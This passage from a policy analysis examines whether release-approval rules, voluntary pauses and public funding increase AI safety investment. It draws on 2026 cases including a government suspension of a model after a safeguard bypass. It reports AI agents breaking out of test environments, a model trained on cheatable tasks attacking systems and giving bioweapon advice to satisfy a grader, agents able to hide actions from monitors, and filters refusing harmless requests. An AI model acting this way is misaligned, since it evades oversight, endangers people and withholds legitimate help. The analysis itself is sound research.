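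AI developers may also be able to comply without doing much research. A developer facing a test for biological dangers could train its model to refuse most questions about biology. This would make the model safer in that respect but less useful to doctors, and the developer would learn little about how to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A regulator that wanted research would have to set a standard that a model could not meet by refusing most questions, perhaps by also testing whether it answered legitimate ones.

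### What a similar rule for AI would need

The car rules gave engineers a measurable target. An inspector could run a car through a fixed driving test and read its emissions in grams per mile, so a company knew how far its cars were from the limit and whether a new design brought them closer. Volkswagen later cheated on such tests, but investigators could expose the fraud by measuring the same gases on the road.

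No instrument can measure the danger of an AI model in this way. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold in casualties and damage from a disaster, which an inspector cannot measure by examining a model. For some dangers, a regulator could set a more measurable standard, such as requiring a model to withstand 1,000 hours of attempts by experts to get help with a nerve agent. A developer whose model failed after 50 hours would have a clear goal, although the result would depend on the experts' skill. Nobody has a comparable measure for the danger that a model will escape its developer's control.

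Companies must also believe that the government will enforce its deadline. In the 1970s, enforcing the original limits might have stopped American carmakers from selling any new cars, which gave the industry a strong argument for delay. An approval rule for new AI models would be easier to enforce in this respect, because customers could keep using older models while a developer worked on its evidence. But the developer would keep earning money from those older models, so it would have less reason to hurry.

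Stable rules can matter to companies as much as lenient ones. In the late 1990s, American carmakers agreed to limits stricter than the law required, partly because regulators promised to keep the rules steady and align federal and Californian standards. AI developers now face different state laws and several competing federal bills, none of which gives them a standard they can expect to last.

It also helps if several companies can meet the standard in different ways. A company with no competitors may avoid looking for a better method if it expects the regulator to respond by tightening the rule, a problem Jaffe and Palmer mention in their review of earlier research. When several companies compete, each risks falling behind if another finds the method first. An outside supplier has even less reason to hold back, because a tighter rule brings it more customers.

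AI has several frontier developers, so if one met a demanding standard, the others would find it harder to claim that the standard was impossible to meet. Outside suppliers could sell tests and filters to every developer, but they are in a weaker position than Corning was, because research on why a model behaves as it does often requires access to its inner workings, which developers may not want to share.

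California established a driving test for measuring car emissions before it set its first emission limits in 1966. A government that wanted to force advances in AI safety might likewise have to develop reliable tests before it could set a useful standard. Tests for misuse of chemical knowledge could be ready fairly soon, but developing tests for loss of control may be one of the hardest research problems.

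## What AI companies did when releases were restricted

The records of medicines, aircraft and cars cover decades, but AI developers may not respond to rules as companies in those industries did. Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce, because governments have rarely kept an AI system off the market. The United States suspended two models in June 2026, and since 2023 China has required an assessment before chatbots are released to the public. The European Union and California regulate frontier developers without requiring approval. Several developers also paused training or moved staff in 2026 without a government order, which gives some idea of how much safety work they do voluntarily.

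### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

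The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied but disputed the decision, arguing that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new models. It also repeated its support for a legal power to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process.

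Anthropic then trained a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

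#### What the order changed

The case supports one part of the argument for approval rules. Anthropic thought the fault was minor, yet it built and tested a fix in under three weeks while it could not sell its best model. Persuasion seems to have achieved less. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

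The repair may have done little for public safety. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have used another model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it named the models, so outsiders could check it. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

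Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocked more of its customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic relaxed the safeguards two months later. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions with the new model, partly because Anthropic now allowed people to look for software flaws with it. Anthropic still blocked requests to write code that exploits those flaws, but by September it was openly permitting part of what had worried the government in June.

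The largest increase in staff came before the June order. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by transferring people from other teams. Outside testers and its own staff also spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The order cannot have caused any of this, but Anthropic may have acted partly because it expected government action. It had been discussing what became Executive Order 14409 with officials since about late April. It also had its own policy on dangerous models and good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal.

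After the suspension, Anthropic promised to create teams to work on the government's priorities, provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and lend staff to government evaluators. It gave no amounts and said the commitments partly reflected existing work. Anthropic also had reasons to cooperate besides lost sales. Bove points out that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which a hostile government could have made harder.

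The suspension also led companies to work together, which was less expected. Developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic later published a draft and asked for criticism. Several companies had a reason to share the work, since any of them could have a model suspended over a fault it considered trivial, but that risk also gives them a reason to write a scale that rates few faults as serious.

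The order followed a report by outside researchers, so it could have discouraged companies from looking for faults. Anthropic instead opened a programme through which outsiders could report more faults. The order could also have interfered with research, because it covered any foreign nationals on Anthropic's safety staff.

#### What one case can show

The Fable 5 case shows that a company can produce a targeted repair quickly when a government order stops its sales. It doesn't show how much of the repair the order caused, because no similar company faced the same fault without an order. Anthropic routinely fixes weaknesses in its safeguards, so it might have trained much the same filter a few weeks later without the order.

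The case is also a poor guide to how companies would behave under a permanent approval rule, because developers would know the standard before it applied, whereas Anthropic had none to prepare for. A Harvard Law Review essay questions the order's legal basis, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to controlled technology does not count as release. These doubts weaken the incentive such orders give for long-term research.

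### Pauses and staff moves without an order

A ban may have little extra effect if developers respond just as strongly to accidents and damage to their reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI took several costly steps in 2026 that no government is known to have ordered.

| When | What prompted the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| From early April | Anthropic's own view that its exposure was growing faster than its defences | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
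| April | Faults in the tasks Anthropic used for training | Froze changes to those tasks for about a month |
| July and August | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that a new model was very good at hacking | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| July and August | Three break-ins by Anthropic's models during outside tests | Anthropic paused hacking tests and its riskier training tasks |
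| 20 September | An OpenAI research model reached the internet through a configuration error | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | Poor results in OpenAI's internal tests | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The staff move at Anthropic is the best evidence that companies act on safety without a ban, because it started two months before the June order and three months before the summer's incidents became public. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Anthropic disclosed the move only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

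Not all of that work counts as safety investment. Engineers who keep a service running protect the company's revenue, and better security protects its trade secrets as well as the public. Anthropic also admits that, in doing this work, it overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where the break-ins happened.

#### Whether the work made models safer

Anthropic's freeze on training tasks dealt with a problem that no release rule would directly address. A model learns partly by attempting tasks and receiving a reward for success. A model that can get the reward by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using and withdrew those tasks until engineers had fixed them.

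Anthropic later tested the effect of such tasks by deliberately training a large model on 80 sets of real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the hacking simulations. The experiment suggests that the April work addressed a real danger, but Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself and does not claim that cheating in training explains every incident.

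OpenAI also reported improvements in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding computer system instead of doing its assigned task. The older model tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI also credits research it had started long before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear how much the incident contributed to the gains.

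Some of the costs will recur. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of the computing it monitors. If that computing cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, monitoring would add $200 million a year. By comparison, experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in total.

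A pause can interrupt safety research as well as commercial work. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped many research programs that used its best models, and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Anthropic's pause halted outside hacking tests, which are a kind of safety work. The length of a pause is therefore a bad measure of a company's safety investment.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up early sales by waiting, but few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision fits Tsoy's model, in which customers pay for safety, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic dangers, which that model leaves out.

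#### Why incidents may not be enough

Most of these responses came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the company began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That disclosure therefore led a competitor to look for faults, which is an argument for requiring companies to report incidents even without an approval rule.

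Government pressure may also have influenced the later steps. By August the United States had suspended one company's best models, and members of Congress had introduced two bills that would allow more suspensions. A developer that pauses voluntarily may be trying to avoid an order. Reputation alone may therefore not explain what companies did in July and August, though this does not affect the evidence from April.

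Companies can also reverse voluntary steps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The index's reviewers, who included Stuart Russell, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its catastrophic-risk team among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

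Outsiders often can't confirm what a company has fixed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and reached the internet while looking for weaknesses.

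An approval rule could require independent checks, but these would face the same scientific limits as a company's own audits. Anthropic says its audits before release gave it no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the summer's break-ins. A regulator relying on those audits would probably have approved the models. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going beyond what it is permitted to do.

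### China's assessment before public release

China has the closest thing to a permanent approval rule for AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch.

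The official standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, appeared in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses such as medicine. It sets these pass marks:

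| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by human reviewers | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

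The American order set no limit on how many harmless requests Anthropic could block when it repaired Fable 5. The last two rows show Chinese requirements that address this problem. A Chinese company cannot pass by training its model to refuse everything sensitive, because the model must also answer legitimate questions, including some about Chinese politics and history.

The pass marks are far too low for catastrophic dangers. A model may give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent. The standard sets no separate pass mark for help with biological weapons or hacking, or for a model that evades human control.

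The company must test more heavily for political content and discrimination than for other risks. It must prepare at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in these two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. That makes at least 850 questions for the two groups and 280 for the rest. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

Companies' work seems to have followed the standard. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. Companies removed problem material from their training data, built keyword lists and added systems that replaced unacceptable answers. The rule did not prevent releases, since the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

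There is less evidence that the rule made companies work on wider dangers. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and it ran its own copy of DeepSeek's open-weight model without any filters the company might use in its app. Still, the Chinese assessment had not led DeepSeek to build safeguards that stayed effective in the downloaded model.

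DeepSeek also received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, as did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, which did not answer the institute's survey either. The grades therefore don't show that China's rule made its companies better or worse than others at preventing catastrophes.

China has published voluntary guidance on dangers such as loss of control and help with weapons, but its release assessment doesn't test for them. No public figures show how much the assessment added to companies' spending, but it suggests that a company asked to pass a test of political content will pay to control that content. A regulator that knew how to write a test for biological dangers might get research on those instead. The Chinese rule also exempts systems that a company uses only internally, so it wouldn't have covered an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

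### The EU rules and California's SB 53

No published study appears to have measured how the EU's rules for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 changed developers' staffing, testing or spending. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU rules until August.

In July 2026, Anthropic signed a European code on labelling AI-generated content. Because of the code, it began adding a hidden watermark to its models' text. It also built a tool to detect the watermark. The EU's rules therefore led to engineering work on identifying AI-written text, not on preventing catastrophes.

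SB 53 and the EU's safety code both require written safety frameworks, which describe how a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through the revisions. Zhu found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' summaries did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes. They left out 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them.

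These results are evidence against the idea that requiring companies to publish safety plans keeps the plans strong. But Zhu measured only texts, and a company can weaken a promise while hiring more safety researchers. The coding is also a weakness, because no other person coded the 710 cases independently. One of Anthropic's Claude models classified them first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually.

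Zhu also describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company seems to have written with these laws in mind. The framework has had four versions since December 2025, and one of its promises follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. Anthropic has used it in practice, to judge the hacking ability of its September models. Yet less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The law requires developers to explain important changes to their plans but largely leaves the content of those plans to them.

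The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omitted several requirements of an earlier California bill that the governor had vetoed, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Each would have required specific work from developers. Even if a future study finds that SB 53 barely changed safety investment, that would not show that an approval rule would also have little effect.

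### The study that would settle the matter

Researchers would need to compare companies that a rule covers with companies it does not, and dangers the regulator tests for with dangers it ignores. Suppose that each group of companies starts with 100 people working on each kind of danger. These figures are invented:

| Companies | Dangers | Staff before the rule | Staff after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
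| Covered by the rule | Tested by the regulator | 100 | 180 |
| Covered by the rule | Not tested | 100 | 90 |
| Not covered | Tested by the regulator | 100 | 130 |
| Not covered | Not tested | 100 | 110 |

The number of staff working on tested dangers rose by 80 at the covered companies and by 30 elsewhere, so the rule added about 50. The number working on other dangers fell by 10 at the covered companies and rose by 10 elsewhere, so the rule reduced it by about 20, leaving a net gain of about 30 people. Counting only staff on tested dangers at the covered companies would show a gain of 80 and miss the reduction in work on other dangers.

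The comparison requires data that governments do not yet collect. Developers already have to send some private reports to regulators under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such reports should say about models used inside companies, including the models' abilities and safeguards. Governments could add to these reports the staff hours, computing and outside contracts devoted to each danger, and have auditors check a sample for product work relabelled as safety work. Collection would have to begin before a new rule took effect. For the EU and California, companies would have to reconstruct the earlier figures from old payroll and computing records.

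To find out whether models became safer, independent evaluators would need to run the same tests on models released before and after the rule, and record serious incidents and near misses. The evaluators should hide the tests from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them.

The biggest difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. Zhu found only twelve that had published safety frameworks, and many of them sell in the same countries, so few would remain outside a large country's rule. A government could improve the comparison by introducing standards for different dangers at different times, in random order. If the standard for hacking took effect a year before the one for biological weapons, each developer's safety work on biological weapons would serve as a comparison during that year. The government would have to announce each date only shortly beforehand,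 or companies would start preparing early.

Supporters of approval rules would have strong evidence if total safety investment rose and results on the hidden tests improved. If investment rose but the results did not improve, companies would mostly be paying for compliance. Better results without higher spending would suggest that developers had removed dangerous abilities or found cheaper safeguards. The rule would then have achieved Russell's main aim without increasing private spending.

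## Who pays for AI safety, and whether public money adds to private money

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so researchers have no baseline for judging how an approval rule affects that spending. Governments and charities publish more, and their safety budgets have grown quickly from a small base.

How much companies spend on safety also affects whether governments should fund the research themselves instead of making companies pay. A public programme of $100 million could change the field if companies spend little. If they already spend billions, it would hardly change the total, though it could still fund work that companies neglect.

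### What counts as safety work

No accounting standard defines safety spending, so companies decide for themselves what to count. The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb also makes it follow customers' instructions, and a company could count all or none of its cost as safety spending. American rules require listed companies to report their total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety.

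Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in September 2026, which showed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). For research done by AI agents, the share was 12%. Safety work included alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

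Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing mainly for safety, 10% for both purposes equally and 84% mainly for capability. Anthropic's method gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the shared work evenly gives 11%, and counting all of it as safety gives 16%.

Computing power is also an incomplete measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure covers only one week at one company, which did the counting itself. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make later ones more reliable.

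The 6% concerns research, but some safety costs arise only when customers use a model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of all their computing. In their made-up example, a company uses 4% of its computing to filter customers' requests and another 4% for research that does not aim at greater capability. Counting the filters as safety work would double the company's apparent safety effort.

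The right definition depends on its purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They would therefore rather classify a harmless project as capability work than let real capability work escape the limit. This suits their purpose, but using their categories to measure safety investment would probably give too low a figure.

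AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing to safety and to publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to its rivals. But a company could meet the minimum with large, useless experiments, and someone would have to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish.

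Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies report how their researchers spend their time and how they divide research spending between capital and labour. An auditor could use those figures to spot a company that bought computing power for safety but had nobody to use it.

### Counting what companies publish

Outsiders can also count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, Anthropic's to 2021 and DeepMind's index only to 2023.

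Google's Gemini, a language model, estimated from each paper's title the probability that the paper was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1, so a paper with a 55% chance of being about safety counted fully and one with a 45% chance did not count. A curve fitted to each company's results showed how its safety share changed over time.

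| Company | Items counted | Trend in the safety share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021–2025 | Clearly falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, 2023–2025 | Rising slightly, with much work on applications and experimental capabilities |

The fall at Anthropic was the most surprising, because the company has a reputation for putting safety first. Judging only by recent publications, a newcomer might rank it level with OpenAI. But the samples are small. Anthropic averaged about 17 of these posts a year, so reclassifying three would change a typical year's share by about 18 percentage points.

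The choice of websites also affects the figures. Anthropic publishes some of its safety research only on a separate alignment site, which the count missed. If 34 of the 86 posts were about safety (40%), adding 15 safety posts from that site would raise the share to 49%. DeepMind's figure has a different bias, because its index includes scientific work that has little to do with chatbots, and it is easier to get a paper listed there than featured on a company's front page.

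A bigger problem is that frontier developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Imagine a company with 20 safety projects and 380 others that publishes all its safety projects and 20 of the others. Half of its publications would be about safety, but only 5% of its projects. The company could raise safety's share of its publications further just by keeping more capability research secret. Publication counts are therefore poor evidence of how much a company invests in safety. The analysis itself includes the caveat that a blog post can represent very different amounts of work at different companies.

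### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose a great deal about its finances. Anthropic's draft prospectus, released before its shares began trading in November 2026, still gave no figure for safety research. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear. It also told investors it expected the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

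Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which cites the public version of the prospectus. These figures don't separate spending on safety from spending on other work.

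The figures suggest that Anthropic spends roughly $270 million to $1.1 billion a year on computing for safety, before salaries. The high end assumes that all of its computing in early 2026 went on research and that safety received 6% of it throughout, which comes to about $540 million in six months. Much of the computing served customers instead, so the low end assumes that research took a quarter of it, which reduces the six-month amount to about $130 million. The estimate depends on two weak assumptions, that one week in July was typical and that research took at least a quarter of the computing.

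Some safety costs would not appear in any research budget. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay can cost a company more than it spends on safety research in a year, but would appear in its accounts only as lower revenue.

The draft prospectus also explains why safety research might lose out even inside a company that takes it seriously. Safety research and model development compete for the same computing, money and skilled researchers, and Anthropic wrote that new models drive customer use and therefore revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was trying to sound like a normal business by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors and avoid lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence about future budgets.

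### Who pays

Several public bodies and charities publish figures that can be compared with this estimate. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

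Britain has done more on AI safety than any other government. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, does its own research, and funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. Another British agency, ARIA, funds work on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the United States, CAISI tests models. Canada has a safety institute, and the European Commission's AI Office hires outside experts to help assess dangerous models.

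| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No figure | Perhaps $0.3–1.1 billion a year | Computing for safety research, without salaries | Very rough; calculated from the 6% share |
| Other frontier developers | No figure | No figure | | |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | Perhaps $1 billion | Published grants from two funds, which include some work outside AI | Good for 2025, but omits unpublished grants; 2026 is a forecast |
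| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | Perhaps $350 million | Money that it gave or directed | 2026 assumes that the second half matches the first |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | Perhaps $250 million | AI safety's likely share of $1 billion for all causes | A guess |
| Eight smaller charitable funders | About $95 million | About $180 million | Mostly grants for AI safety | Rough, with some double counting |
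| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | No separate figure | Its yearly budget, including testing | Fairly firm |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million | £27 million | Total fund, not a yearly budget | Firm, but includes company and charity money |
| UK ARIA | £59 million | Same programme | Total over several years | Firm as a plan |
| US CAISI | About $10 million | No separate figure | Set aside in fiscal 2024 for the body it replaced | Firm but old |
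| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Same programme | Total over five years | Firm as a plan |
| European AI Office | About €9 million | Same contracts | Outside technical help over several years | Firm as a plan |

Together, the government programmes average perhaps $100–150 million a year over the years they cover. Charities gave about four times as much in 2025. If research takes a quarter of Anthropic's computing, the company's computing for safety research alone probably costs more than all these government programmes together. The government total leaves out most university grants and every programme in Asia.

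Adding up the whole table would be misleading, because it could count some money twice and the figures cover different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have contributed to the Alignment Project, so part of its fund is private money spent through a public body. Charitable funders also give to each other. The British institute's budget covers testing as well as research, while Anthropic's 6% excludes the filters that protect its customers.

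Growth in private spending on AI safety is easier to establish than the total. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022, and its published grants in 2025 were more than five times that. In 2023, the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together probably cost about $32 million a year. That estimate is based on guesses about the number of staff and assumes that each cost twice their salary, a method that would leave out most of today's spending on computing.

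General AI budgets are much larger than AI safety budgets and should be counted separately. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A commission on national security had recommended $16 billion. Most of that research aims to make AI more useful or to apply it in other sciences, so the $3.3 billion does not measure public funding for safety.

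#### Charitable money that comes from AI companies

Company money and charitable money are also becoming harder to separate. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 5% of Anthropic's shares are to go to a Public Benefit Fund. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the company's value at more than $1 trillion, so the fund's stake could be worth over $50 billion, about 90 times what charities gave to AI safety in 2025. But the fund is not required to spend the money on safety.

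NPR also reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. A gift of 1% of that to safety research would exceed all the charitable money expected in 2026. Researchers who depended on such gifts might hesitate to recommend that a regulator block Anthropic's next model. Government money avoids that conflict, although a government that wants its own companies to win can have a conflict too.

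### Whether public research draws in private money

Public money crowds in private money if it leads companies to spend more of their own, and crowds it out if it leads them to spend less. The worked example of a developer facing an approval rule can show that either is possible. In that example, each $0.5 billion of research cut the developer's remaining risk by 63%.

| Invented case | Developer spends | Risk left |
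|---|---|---|
| No rule, no public research | $0.09 billion | 83% |
| No rule, government does the same $0.09 billion of work first | Nothing | 83% |
| No rule, public research halves the cost of each step | $0.22 billion | 42% |
| Approval rule, no public research | $1.50 billion | 5% |
| Approval rule, public research halves the cost of each step | $0.92 billion | 2.5% |

When the government does safety work that a company would have done anyway, it saves the company money without making anyone safer. When public scientists find a cheaper safety method, an unregulated company does more safety work, because each dollar now prevents more harm. A company under an approval rule instead spends less, because it had already paid for most of the safety worth buying. A government with such a rule should therefore expect public money to replace some private spending, even as systems become safer.

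#### Defence research

Good evidence on crowding in is hard to get because governments often fund research in industries that are already promising, where companies would have spent more anyway. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) avoided this problem by using defence research budgets, which countries usually raise for political reasons, such as a war or a terrorist attack, and not because the aircraft industry has good commercial prospects. They predicted how much extra public money each industry would receive if a country's defence research budget grew and the industry kept its usual share. They then measured what happened to private research spending, using data on industries in rich OECD countries and on individual French companies.

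A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 4–6%, depending on the version of the paper. This effect is called crowding in. Companies employed more researchers, so the increase was not just higher pay for the same people. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

The percentages can mislead when applied to AI safety, because the same percentage can mean very different dollar amounts. If the government funds $100 million of an industry's research and companies fund $500 million, an extra $10 million of public money would bring in about $25 million of private money at the middle of that range. If companies fund only $50 million, it would bring in about $2.5 million. Nobody can work out the equivalent figure for AI safety, where public funding is small and private funding is unknown.

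Defence funding also differs from a research grant because the government pays the company directly and often buys the resulting product. Both give the company a reason to add its own money. A public body that studies how AI models deceive their users does not offer companies contracts or buy their products.

#### Medical grants

Medical research is a closer match, because the public money goes mostly to universities. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own field, and separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, decide which to fund. An application's success depends partly on which rivals its committee reviewed. Some areas of research therefore received more money than others for reasons unrelated to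 their promise, and the study compared how much companies later patented in each area.

An extra $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More than half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed most of the benefit.

The result shows that companies built on public science instead of just letting it replace their own. They had a strong reason to, since a drug company can patent a treatment and sell it after paying for the trials that the regulator requires. But the result measures patents rather than spending, so it doesn't show how many private dollars each public dollar attracted.

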